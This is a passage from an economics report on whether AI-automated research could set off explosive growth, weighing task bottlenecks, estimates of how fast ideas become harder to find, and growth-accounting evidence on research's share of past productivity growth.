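In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They first calculate the gain if the tasks that software does today became infinitely productive. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. At an elasticity of 0.5, output would grow by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.02. As Jones told a Stanford audience in May 2026, "we'd be just 2% richer with infinite software". At an elasticity of 0.3, the value they prefer, the gain is under 1%.

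They repeat the calculation for cognitive work, which they define as anything a remote worker could do on a computer and take to be a third of GDP. Making all of this work infinitely productive would raise output by about 19% at an elasticity of 0.3 (the paper gives 18%) and by 50% at 0.5. At 0.75, output would be 3.4 times as high.

These numbers have little to do with automated research. The software example holds all other inputs fixed and assumes that the infinite software does only the tasks software already does and isn't used to discover anything. If an AI system designed a better battery, the calculation would leave out the battery's contribution to GDP.

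### A simulation of gradual automation

The second half of Jones and Tonetti's paper does include discovery. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, which produces ideas that make machines much better at their tasks and people slightly better at theirs. When a machine can do a task more cheaply than a worker, firms automate it. This raises output, which pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. They set λ at 1 and β at 3, so r is again 1/3.

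In the slower version of the simulation, machines keep improving as quickly as they have in American private business since 1950. In the faster version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

| | Past patterns continue | Whole economy behaves like the computer sector |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement of machines, relative to people | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
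| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Economic growth | 2% at the start, 2.5% by 2075 | 4.2% at the start, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite shortly before 2060 |

If past patterns continue, two generations of AI progress add half a percentage point to growth. Even in the faster version, where the feedback is about twice as strong as necessary for an explosion, the explosion takes around 40 years because the last human tasks limit output until machines take them over. The faster version also assumes that growth starts at twice its actual rate, without explaining this sudden break with the past.

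Jones and Tonetti try three endings for each version: machines eventually do every task, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or 3% of tasks stay human forever. When past patterns continue, the three paths are almost identical for 75 years. After that, full automation leads to explosive growth, whereas with 3% of tasks permanently human, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the computer-sector version, too, income stays finite if some essential tasks always need a person.

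The exact figures are still changing, though the slow version has stayed slow throughout. Output in 2060 was 19% above trend in a January draft by Jones and Tonetti and is 13% above trend in the March draft. In the faster version, growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Charles Jones's slides from May, instead of nearly 10%.

A more basic limitation is that the simulation can't show what happens if AI automates research before the rest of the economy. Its laboratories buy research with ordinary output, so research always has the same mix of human and machine tasks as the economy as a whole. If thinking makes up more of research than of farming, building and retail, research could lose its human bottlenecks sooner than the simulation implies.

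### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

Davidson and colleagues extend their model to answer the bottleneck argument, and find that growth can still explode when tasks are poor substitutes if automation is fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a similar model of research tasks, but only for AI software, and its condition shows why the speed of automation matters.

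Suppose a fixed number of researchers do all the tasks that AI can't, and AI does the rest in unlimited quantities. If AI now takes over half of the remaining human tasks, there are twice as many people for each task that is left. There are also half as many weak links. At an elasticity of 0.5, each of these changes doubles research effort, so the maximum rises fourfold. In general, it is proportional to

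(human share of tasks)^(−1 ÷ (1 − elasticity))

Meanwhile, ideas get harder to find. Let μ (mu) be the percentage by which the human share shrinks when technology improves by 1%. The maximum research effort then rises by μ ÷ (1 − elasticity) per cent. Automation outruns the bottleneck if

λ × μ ÷ (1 − elasticity) > β

With λ = 1, β = 3.1 and an elasticity of 0.5, μ has to be above 1.55, which means that each doubling of technology must automate about two thirds of the tasks that people still do. The share of tasks left to people has to keep shrinking at that pace, though it never has to reach zero.

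A second condition applies because the quantity of AI work is limited. If AI takes over more tasks while the number of chips stays the same, each task gets less computing. For each 1% rise in technology, the percentage gain in AI's efficiency, multiplied by λ, must therefore exceed β. Both conditions must hold, and the slower of the two kinds of progress determines the overall pace.

Jones and Tonetti's model contains much the same race. They give an approximate measure of the strength of the feedback, and growth explodes if it is above 1:

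(yearly improvement of people + automation rate ÷ (1 − elasticity)) ÷ growth of output

The automation rate is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth of output appears because research spending grows at the same rate. For the slow version this gives (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or 0.98. For the fast version it gives about 2.1. (Their exact formula gives 0.95 and 2.06.)

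The two sides agree that automation can happen fast enough to overcome bottlenecks, but disagree about whether it will do so soon. By the approximate formula, an automation rate of 1.75% a year would put the economy at the threshold, and the slow version has a rate of 1.7%. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation rates by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and say when machines took them over, a method too imprecise to distinguish between those two rates. Being slightly above or below the threshold makes almost no difference this century, though doubling the automation rate makes an enormous difference.

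### Is automation speeding up?

Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that Jones and Tonetti rely too heavily on the past. They calibrate their model on more than 40 years of data, but the reasons to expect something different come mostly from the last three to five years. Coey suggests that AI may change numbers the model treats as fixed. If scientists can find and combine earlier work more easily, β may fall, and if they can direct their efforts better, λ may rise. Coey was responding to the January draft, and the computer-sector version in the March draft partly addresses his criticism, though it also uses data (1987 to 2017) from before the recent progress in AI.

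He also objects to the model's structure. It has only one stock of ideas, so AI that improves AI looks the same as any other invention. New ideas improve all machine tasks equally, although firms would have strong reasons to direct their research at whichever tasks were holding them back. The model also has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment while the human workforce grows by 1% a year.

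These are good objections, and the point about aiming research at bottlenecks seems the strongest, because an invention would help most at a bottleneck. But Coey offers these objections as suggestions for better models and does not calculate what difference they would make. He concedes that proposing extensions is much easier than building them.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates how fast the human share of AI research is shrinking. It combines measurements by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, with an assumption about how many research tasks are very long. METR estimates the length, in human working time, of the software and research tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, and finds that this length has doubled every four to seven months.

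The paper expresses each condition as a return that must exceed 1. The return is 3.45 for taking over tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions hold in 49% of the paper's simulations. These calculations use an elasticity of 0.61, which is higher than either Benjamin Jones or Jones and Tonetti assume.

If this is right, the main obstacle to an explosion in AI software is the efficiency of AI, not human bottlenecks. However, the model counts only the computing that runs AI researchers, not the computing they need for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists experiments among the possible bottlenecks and notes that AI companies often devote much of their computing to them.

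Applying the 3.45 to other sciences would also be a mistake, because METR's tasks can be done on a computer. Completing longer programming tasks doesn't show whether AI can culture cells or repair a vacuum pump. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) agrees that fast automation could overcome hard tasks, but adds that data are lacking on which tasks will stay hard and how much they would slow progress.

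### When some research stays manual

The argument that automation can overcome bottlenecks holds only if the human share of research keeps shrinking. Without general-purpose robots, that share may stop shrinking. Specialised machines can take over many laboratory tasks, but some fixed share of research may always need human hands. If so, μ is zero once AI has taken over everything else, and the condition fails regardless of how quickly AI did so. Research effort then has a maximum, while ideas keep getting harder to find.

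The maximum gain could still be high. Suppose 10% of what human researchers do stays manual, and AI becomes infinitely productive at the other 90%. Suppose also that half of the existing machine tasks belong to ordinary equipment that does not improve. In Benjamin Jones's model, the remaining share is 1/15 for manual work plus 1/6 for equipment, or 7/30. At an elasticity of 0.5, research becomes about 18 times as productive, far below the 225 times in his example with perfect machines. At β = 3.1, technology would eventually reach about 2.6 times the level on its old path, equal to about 94 years of progress at 1% a year. That multiple would be about 2.0 at an elasticity of 0.3 and about 4.8 at 0.7.

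A permanently manual share of research tasks therefore rules out an explosion in this model, but still allows a very large one-time gain. Hiring could raise the maximum gain. Only one or two in every thousand people are researchers, so the world could employ many more technicians. Ten times the technicians and equipment would give ten times the research effort. A second tenfold increase would need about a tenth of the world's population, and a third would need more people than there are.

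The other is to make manual work more productive without automating it. Coey points out that the Jones and Tonetti model treats each task as either human or automated, whereas people often use AI to do a task better. An AI that designs better experiments could make each hour of lab work more productive. But if β is about 3, keeping growth accelerating by this route alone would require each 1% improvement in technology to make technicians more than 3% more productive. Jones and Tonetti assume 0.5%, a number they chose by introspection. The true figure for laboratory work with AI could be much higher, but it would have to be more than six times as high, even in the slowest manual tasks.

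Some critics of the weak-link argument expect robots to remove the weak links. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones and Tonetti, Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots around the end of this decade, and thinks this accounts for approximately all of the disagreement about growth rates. On that view, the forecast of fast growth depends on robots, which this report's question excludes.

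## Estimates of how fast ideas become harder to find

Removing every bottleneck would achieve little if ideas became harder to find faster than AI could add research effort. The size of this problem depends on β. Economists who model automated research usually set β at about 3 for the whole economy, which makes r about 1/3, and at about 0.2 for computer chips, which makes r about 5. The best-known source for both values of β is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020).

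### How to measure research productivity

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by research effort. If 1,000 researchers once produced growth of 2% a year and the same growth now takes 4,000, research productivity has fallen by three quarters. In Romer's model, research productivity would stay the same.

For the whole economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses growth in total factor productivity as the output of research. It measures research effort by dividing American spending on R&D and similar investments, including software, books and films, by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of graduates the money could have hired, although laboratories spent part of it on equipment and materials. The estimates therefore describe research in which thinking and experiments grow together,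 so they don't show what would happen if AI multiplied only the thinking.

Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold by this measure, while TFP growth fell by almost half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

The number of transistors on a chip has tended to double every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment, and found that keeping up this pace took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Some of these companies also do unrelated research, and the estimate ranges from 8 to 26 times depending on how their budgets are divided.

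"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates β by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which technology improves, with λ set at 1. In chips, research productivity fell by 6.8% a year while transistor density rose by 35% a year, so β is about 0.2. In the whole economy, research productivity fell by about 5% a year while total factor productivity rose by about 1.5%, so β is above 3. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the whole economy only because chip companies increased their research so quickly and improved the technology so much.

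The table gives results from the 2017 draft. The published version puts β for the whole economy at 3.1. The last column is 1 ÷ β.

| | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |
| Soybean yields, 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
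| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% | −0.9 to 2.5 | 0.4 or more |
| Stock-market companies, over three decades | −4.5% to −14.5% | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |

The estimates differ greatly between fields. They imply that a permanent tenfold rise in research effort would eventually raise corn yields 40% to 70% above their old path. The same rise would increase chip density 100,000-fold relative to its old path, if physical limits did not prevent it.

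Estimates also depend on how research effort is measured. Research productivity in cancer treatment fell by 5.7% a year if effort is counted in clinical trials, but by only 0.6% a year if it is counted in publications.

"Harder to find" here refers to percentage improvements. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the draft, objects that it is unsurprising if doubling the density of a chip takes more people when the chip is already millions of times as dense as early ones. At 35% a year, density rose more than three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so each unit of research effort added nearly 200,000 times as many transistors per chip at the end as at the beginning. By that measure, chip research became far more productive. But economic growth is also measured as a percentage, so the percentage measure is the right one for this question.

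### How firm are the numbers for the whole economy?

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, re-examined the American data with statistical methods that allow for random fluctuations in TFP. The main difficulty is that research effort and TFP both rose fairly steadily from 1948 to 2014, with a correlation of 0.974, so it is very hard to tell steep diminishing returns from heavy duplication of work. They calculate that the 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for estimating β and λ separately.

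Their best fit has β at 5.4 and λ at 1.3, with standard errors of 2.5 and 0.8, so neither estimate is reliable on its own. Their estimate of the ratio r is more reliable. It is about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06, provided that λ is positive. With r at 0.25, a tenfold rise in research effort would eventually make technology about 1.8 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, compared with 2.1 times at β = 3.1 and λ = 1.

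Not knowing λ and β separately makes little difference to the eventual gain from AI, but a large difference to its timing. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 1.55 instead of 1 and 3.1, so that r stays the same. A tenfold rise in effort then raises TFP growth from 1% to 3.2% a year at first, instead of to 10%. After ten years, technology is 19% above its old path instead of 48%. It still ends up 2.1 times as high as on the old path, but much later.

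Erdil and colleagues also could not reject, at the usual level of statistical confidence, the hypothesis that λ is zero, which would mean that research effort has no effect on TFP. They conclude that the data give only weak evidence that this measure of effort influences TFP at all. This is more likely because American R&D spending is a poor measure of the research behind American productivity than because research has no effect. Some of that research took place abroad or never appeared in an R&D budget.

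TFP is also hard to measure. Estimates of China's TFP growth between 1978 and 2004 range from 3.6% a year to roughly zero, depending largely on which GDP figures economists use. Estimates for the United States are less controversial, but they still depend on how much growth economists attribute to education or to better use of existing resources.

An r of 1/4 to 1/3 is therefore a reasonable estimate for the whole economy if research effort drives TFP as the equation assumes. The American data provide little evidence for that assumption.

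### Software

Software might be easier to study because its performance is easier to measure. Erdil and colleagues studied the progress of Stockfish, a free chess program, from 2013 to 2024, measured by how much less computing each version needed to play at a given level. Most of the improvement was gradual, but efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added a neural network. If a statistical model ignored such jumps, one lucky idea could look like a general trend.

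Effort is harder to measure, even for chess. One could count only the people working on the leading chess programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow group usually grows faster, so counting only that group makes the returns to research, r, look lower. If the developers also had more and more computing for their tests, some of the progress came from that computing, and crediting it all to the developers would make r too high.

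The same problems affect estimates for AI itself. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, review estimates for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error). In all three fields, the estimates put substantial probability above r = 1, the point at which software research could keep accelerating by itself, but the ranges also extend below it. Counting papers misses ideas from other fields, and counting AI companies' staff and computing misses academic work. Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for r above 1 suggestive but very uncertain.

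Even the low end of these estimates could be well above 1/3, so automated research might run short of ideas much later in AI software than in the whole economy. This wouldn't help with crop yields unless better AI also made crop research more productive.

### Are companies really finding fewer ideas?

Research has grown but TFP growth has not, and from this Bloom and colleagues infer that ideas have become harder to find. They do not count ideas for the economy as a whole. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, split this inference into two steps, from research to patents and from patents to growth. They matched American patents since 1977 to census records covering nearly all private employers outside farming.

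Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017. When a company increased its R&D by 10%, it obtained about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and 4.8% more at the end. The results are similar for frequently cited patents and for "breakthrough" patents, whose wording was new at the time but became common later.

The link between patents and growth did not weaken either. In the late 1970s, if a company's stock of patents grew by an extra ten percentage points over five years, its sales per worker typically grew by an extra 1.2 points. By the 2010s, the figure was 3.7 points. After allowing for their patents, size and age, the growth that patenting companies had in common rose until the early 1990s and then fell back to about where it had started.

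These findings conflict less than the title suggests. A patent is one new idea, whereas Bloom and colleagues measure percentage improvements. If each patent improves technology by the same fixed amount, companies need more patents each year to keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate, even if each patent costs no more than before. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more patents a year need not make the stock of patents grow faster. In their breakdown of sales growth, patents account for one to four percentage points in each five-year period, with no upward trend, although R&D roughly tripled.

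A company can also use a patent to take customers from its rivals, so its patents and sales could stay closely linked even if the economy gained less from each idea. Fort and colleagues suggest that common growth may have declined because ideas now spread less from company to company. If so, each idea is worth less to the economy, which affects growth in much the same way as ideas becoming harder to find.

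In *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank where Goldschlag works, argues that even millions of AI geniuses might not bring a productivity boom, because a lack of good research did not hold growth back. It lists other possible causes of slow growth, including slower spread of ideas, slower workforce growth, regulation, and large companies that use political connections to keep out competitors.

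How much this would limit AI depends on the cause. If a slower-growing workforce lowers growth by a fixed half a percentage point, a large enough flow of new ideas will outweigh it. But if ideas no longer spread beyond the companies that come up with them, each additional idea from an AI researcher will be worth less too.

### Research spread over more products

The rival "second-wave" growth models, in which extra researchers spread out over extra products, offer another explanation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, a review by Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), reports some support for this. Ang and Madsen used data from 26 countries between 1870 and 2010 and obtained a result equivalent to a β of only 0.02 after allowing for the growing variety of products.

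Bloom and colleagues studied chips and crops partly to test this theory, since research productivity within each product should be constant if it is right. But their results don't settle the matter. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, the economist Philip Trammell describes how other economists have defended the theory. When a product becomes too hard to improve, companies may replace it with a new one that is easier to improve. Research productivity would then fall in any product that economists follow for decades, but not in the economy as a whole.

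Trammell thinks diminishing returns explain most of the fall in research productivity, but he takes the second-wave models seriously because many growth theorists accept them. He also found that nearly all of them have the strange implication that an economy could produce unlimited output almost immediately by giving up products fast enough. If 1,000 researchers work on 1,000 products, and one researcher can improve one product by 2% a year, giving up half of the products would leave two researchers on each remaining one, which would then improve by 4% a year. Giving up 90% would raise the rate to 20%. Consumers would have less choice, but the models assume that a large enough quantity of the remaining goods makes up for this. Any country could have tried giving up products at any time, so something must be wrong with the models or with the way the world does research.

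Adding researchers to the same product may soon stop helping. Trammell finds this fairly plausible, since no team, however brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. Each product would then have a maximum rate of improvement, however many AI researchers worked on it. In his example of full automation, growth still rises without limit, though perhaps slowly, because robots build more robots ever more efficiently. Without robots, growth would stay close to the maximum rate of product improvement. Nobody knows what that rate is, but chips improved by 35% a year for decades.

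The other possibility is that companies have wasted research on an enormous scale, because each of them needs its own product to make a profit. Trammell considers this much less plausible. If it is true, AI researchers that coordinated their work on a few products could produce extremely fast growth without building anything, and without being cleverer or more numerous than the human researchers of a few generations ago. The organisation of AI researchers would then matter more than their number, and companies that used AI to invent slightly different versions of the same product would gain little.

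### Bureaucracy and badly run research

People may have become worse at organising the search for ideas, rather than ideas becoming harder to find. Trammell mentions the entrepreneur Patrick Collison's suggestion that red tape and changes in culture have made researchers much less productive. Trammell also mentions a model in which the benefits of a larger research workforce disappear because companies put more effort into protecting their existing profits. Bloom and colleagues accept that such "defensive" research may be part of the explanation, along with cuts to basic research.

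Some statistical evidence points the same way. According to Almeida and colleagues, Klüppel and Knott measured research productivity directly and got results equivalent to a β between −0.02 and −0.24, which would mean that earlier knowledge makes further progress slightly easier. Klüppel and Knott still found a large fall in total research productivity, which they suspect happened because companies manage R&D less well than they used to and leave too much of it to universities.

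This explanation is the most favourable to automated research. If β is close to zero, the gain from adding AI researchers doesn't fade as technology advances. But AI would have to avoid whatever slowed people down. AI researchers might need fewer grant applications and committee meetings, but they would still need permission to test a drug on patients or build a pilot plant. And companies could use AI for defensive research as easily as for anything else.

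### Would β be lower for AI?

Even if Bloom and colleagues are right about people, β might be lower for machines, because part of the estimate for people may reflect the growing amount that new researchers have to learn. Benjamin Jones gave evidence of this growing burden in 2009, showing that inventors were getting their first patents at a later age and working in larger teams. However, as Fort and colleagues point out, he used a model to connect these trends to economic growth and did not measure their effect on output.

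Being able to absorb far more knowledge would give AI an initial advantage, but it would lower β only if AI could also keep up with the growing literature using few extra resources.

Nobody has measured how much of β comes from the burden of knowledge. The rest presumably comes from fishing out, which AI could not avoid. As a rough illustration, if the burden accounts for half of a β of 3.1 and AI avoids it completely, β falls to 1.55 and r rises to about 0.65. Ten times the research effort would then eventually make technology 4.4 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, instead of 2.1 times. The burden would have to account for more than two thirds of β for r to rise above 1, the level at which automated research could set off explosive growth on its own.

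AI might also find ideas that people miss because they know only one field. Many inventions combine existing ideas. Thomas Edison, for example, said he thought of electric lighting networks by combining his light bulb with the way companies already distributed gas. An AI that knows every field could look for combinations that no single person would think of.

Whether companies would use AI in this way is less clear. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models companies that choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. Combinations of distant ideas fail more often but bring larger advances when they succeed. AI makes all combinations easier, especially distant ones, but it also helps rivals replace each invention sooner, which makes large risks less worthwhile. Under some conditions, companies first respond to automation with bolder research, then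 turn to small improvements once AI does more of the work. Progress may still speed up because small improvements come more often, but in some simulations it eventually slows.

Bazzichi and colleagues also describe models by Joshua Gans that produce nearly the opposite pattern. In these, moderately capable AI encourages scientists to fill gaps in well-known fields, and only very capable AI leads them to explore new ones.

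The early evidence is mixed. Hao and colleagues studied papers published between 1980 and 2025 and found that natural scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but that the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. The scientists who adopted AI may have been more productive anyway, and more papers don't necessarily mean more useful ideas. On the other hand, Hill and Stein found that basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased after the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Neither study estimates β, so there is no good evidence yet that AI changes it in either direction.

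### Harder to find, or exhausted?

More research still brings more progress when ideas are getting harder to find, though each advance takes more research, unless the world has a finite stock of useful ideas and human or AI researchers have already found them all. MIT IDE (2017), a brief from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy about the work of Bloom and colleagues, compares ideas to oil. Geologists repeatedly predicted that oil production was about to peak, and then companies found more in deep water and in shale, where it cost more to extract.

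Many individual technologies have limits. No motor can turn more than 100% of its electricity into motion, and transistors can't be smaller than atoms. So far, growth has continued because people have moved to other technologies. The objection is that the supply of new technologies may also be limited.

Growth needs each generation of ideas to be better than the last, so a large supply of new ideas isn't enough. Almeida and colleagues endorse the usual reply to the concern that ideas are getting harder to find, which is that ideas can be combined in so many ways that the world will never run out. For example, 100 ingredients can form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three, and about 10^30 groups of any size, but nearly all of these would make a bad soup. We can't tell from the number of combinations how many are useful, or how much better the best undiscovered ones are than those people already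 know.

Even if the supply of ideas is unlimited, growth may not continue in practice. A world with 1,000 times today's technology would need about two billion times today's research effort to keep growing at today's rate if β is 3.1, but only four times today's effort if β is 0.2.

American data show little sign that ideas are about to run out. If they were, research productivity should be falling faster and faster. In Bloom and colleagues' figures, it fell by a factor of about 4.7 between the 1960s and the 1980s, but by a factor of only 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s. This is weak evidence, partly because the computer boom of the 1990s temporarily raised TFP growth.

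If technology has a limit, how far away it is matters more than the fact that it exists. Suppose technology can never become more than five times as advanced as it is today. At 1% growth a year, people would reach that limit in about 160 years. If AI got there in 20 years, growth would average about 8% a year and then stop. The exhaustion objection therefore rules out endless growth, but not a few decades of very fast growth.

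Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that once AI can do all AI research, AI software could still improve by a factor of one million to ten quadrillion before reaching its limits. That equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. The range is wide because little is known about these limits, even though the field is well studied.

### Research effort beyond the historical range

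Between 1948 and 2014, American research effort rose nearly 30-fold while total factor productivity rose about 2.5-fold. AI could increase the thinking part of research by far more than 30-fold, and in a few years instead of 66. Predicting the effects of such an increase requires extending the equation well beyond the data used to estimate it.

A sudden rise in research effort might produce much less progress than a gradual one of the same size. Bloom and colleagues say duplication and a shortage of talent could well be serious problems if a country tried to double its research effort within a year, but less so if it took decades. λ may therefore be lower in the short run. AI would avoid the shortage of talent, but many copies of the same model might all work on the same idea.

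More data of the same kind would not help much, because effort and technology would keep rising together. This is one reason to prefer experiments, as Ho and Whitfill do. For example, an AI company could give some research teams ten times as many AI researchers as others, but the same amount of computing for their tests, and compare their progress. The company could learn a lot about λ and about bottlenecks in AI research within months. Measuring β would take longer, because the technology has to advance a long way before anyone can see how much harder further advances have become.

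## How much past growth came from research

Estimates of β and r are based on the assumption that research drives total factor productivity. If much of past growth had other causes, multiplying research effort would raise incomes by less than the idea production function implies.

Economists look for the causes with growth accounting, which splits the growth of output per hour of work (labour productivity) into parts. First they multiply the growth in capital per hour by capital's share of income. In American private business outside farming, capital per hour has grown by about 2.5% a year since 1987 and capital earns a bit over a third of income, so capital deepening explains about 0.9 percentage points of growth a year. They do something similar for changes in the workforce, such as better education. Whatever growth remains is TFP growth. For 1987 to 2024, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics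 (2026), in *Total Factor Productivity*, divides labour productivity growth of 2.0% a year into 0.9 points from capital deepening, 0.3 from the workforce and 0.9 from TFP. (The parts add up to 2.1 because of rounding.)

### The case that research contributed little

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett use slightly older figures from the same source in their Epoch AI essay. Labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and TFP by about 0.8%. The Bureau attributes 0.2 percentage points of this to research that private firms paid for. Erdil and Barnett add 0.2 points for public research, because Fieldhouse and Mertens attributed a quarter of TFP growth to it in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023). The total of 0.4 points is half of TFP growth but only a fifth of labour productivity growth. Capital deepening accounted for about half of labour productivity growth, and Erdil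 and Barnett attribute much of the rest to better management, learning by doing and the spread of existing knowledge.

Spending seems consistent with this. The United States spends about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on private R&D. Capital deepening supplied 50% of productivity growth and private R&D 10%, the same five-to-one ratio.

Erdil and Barnett also compare how strongly output responds to labour and to research. An extra 1% of labour, from people or machines, would raise output by about 0.6%. They think an extra 1% of R&D would raise it by about a fifth as much, or 0.12%. Even if research caused all TFP growth, as Bloom and colleagues assume, the gain would be about 0.3%. This is why Erdil and Barnett value automating ordinary work more highly than automating research.

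They nonetheless concede that fully automated R&D would by itself probably add at least a few percentage points a year to growth, and their own numbers support this. At an elasticity of 0.12, a tenfold rise in research effort raises output by 32%, or almost three extra percentage points of growth a year if the gain arrives over a decade. At an elasticity of 0.3, the same rise in effort doubles output.

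Their comparison also depends partly on robots, because ordinary work includes manual work. Without general-purpose robots, AI could take over little more than cognitive work, and Jones and Tonetti put the gain from infinite productivity in cognitive work at only 19% to 50%. In that case, the gains from research are similar in size, although laboratory bottlenecks could prevent research effort from rising tenfold.

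### What the 0.2 points measure

In *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics says its 0.2-point figure covers only spillovers, the benefits that reach firms other than the one that paid for the research. If a drug company develops a medicine and a rival builds on it to make a better one, the figure includes the rival's gain but not the first company's own return, which statisticians record as income from a capital asset. In the 2026 accounts, growth in research assets adds another 0.1 points a year. The Bureau says the total effect of research includes both.

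This weakens the argument from spending. Firms decide how much research to do based on what they expect to earn from it themselves, but the 0.2 points are what other firms gain. The two five-to-one ratios therefore probably match by coincidence.

The figure also depends on an assumed rate of return. The Bureau calculates it as

contribution to growth = assumed return × yearly increase in the stock of research ÷ output

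The Bureau assumed that private research earns a return of 30% a year, according to its *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012). If the stock of private research grows each year by an amount equal to 0.7% of output, it adds 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.2 percentage points, to annual growth. At an assumed return of 60%, it would add about 0.4 points. The 30% figure is based on many studies of firms, industries and individual projects, but growth accounting can't show whether it is right. For public research, the Bureau assumed a return of only 10% and admitted that it had essentially one study to support that figure.

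Fieldhouse and Mertens have better evidence on public research. They classified all the major changes since the Second World War in the research budgets of five American agencies, including NASA and the National Institutes of Health. They used statistical controls to isolate changes that came largely as a surprise and had no other obvious link to productivity. Then they tracked productivity over the following 15 years. Extra civilian research raised TFP, though the effect became clear only after eight to 15 years. The results for military research were inconclusive.

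In the December 2025 version of *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens put the return on civilian government research at 140% to 210% a year, down from 150% to 300% in the 2023 version but still many times the Bureau's 10%. They also lowered the share of postwar TFP growth that they attribute to this research, from a quarter to at least a fifth, which barely changes Erdil and Barnett's total. It matters more that Erdil and Barnett apply this share, an average for the whole postwar period, to the years since 1988. Government research grew faster in the early decades, so its recent contribution may be smaller.

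### Better technology makes investment worthwhile

A bakery with enough ovens has no reason to buy another until something changes, such as the invention of an oven that bakes twice as fast. When it buys the new oven, growth accountants record the purchase as capital deepening. The Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledged in a 2012 technical note that growth accounting picks up only "proximate influences", so it credits investment alone when technical progress makes better capital possible.

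Dividing TFP growth by 1 − α, as in the condition for explosive growth, includes the investment that TFP growth causes in its contribution. With α, capital's share of income, at 0.36, each 1% rise in TFP accounts for a rise of about 1.6% in output per hour. The last column of the table applies this formula to the Bureau's figures for 1987 to 2024.

| Source of growth | Standard accounts (points a year) | Investment traced to its cause (points a year) |
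|---|---|---|
| TFP | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Changes in the workforce | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Capital | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Capital still accounts for 0.2 points because it grew slightly faster than output. Calculated the same way, Erdil and Barnett's estimate for research rises from 0.4 points to about 0.6, or from a fifth of labour productivity growth to a third. Adding the direct return on private research raises research's share to roughly two fifths.

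A large part of TFP growth still has no link to measured research, and Erdil and Barnett's argument is stronger on this point. TFP varies between countries and over time for many other reasons. Charles Jones points out that it fell for two decades in Italy and Spain, although clearly neither country had lost that many years' worth of ideas. He attributes the fall to misallocation, meaning that workers and capital went to less productive uses.

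Some of the other sources of growth, however, depend on research. Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, note that learning by doing usually begins after a firm introduces a new product or process. Aircraft makers became much better at building each model with practice, but engineers had to design the model first.

### Growth accounts that start from ideas

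In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, Fernald and Jones (2014) use semi-endogenous growth theory to explain total factor productivity, and conclude that research was the main source of growth. American output per hour grew by about 2% a year between 1950 and 2007. They attribute 0.4 percentage points of this to improvements in the workforce, almost none to capital measured relative to output, and the other 1.6 to growth in the number of researchers in the advanced economies. A rising share of workers in research accounts for 1.2 of those points, and population growth for 0.4.

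Charles Jones's later accounting in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* gives a lower figure. Of 2% annual growth in income per person, he attributes 1.0 percentage points to ideas, 0.5 to education, 0.2 to a larger share of people working, and 0.3 to reduced misallocation, mainly because falling discrimination let more women and Black Americans use their talents.

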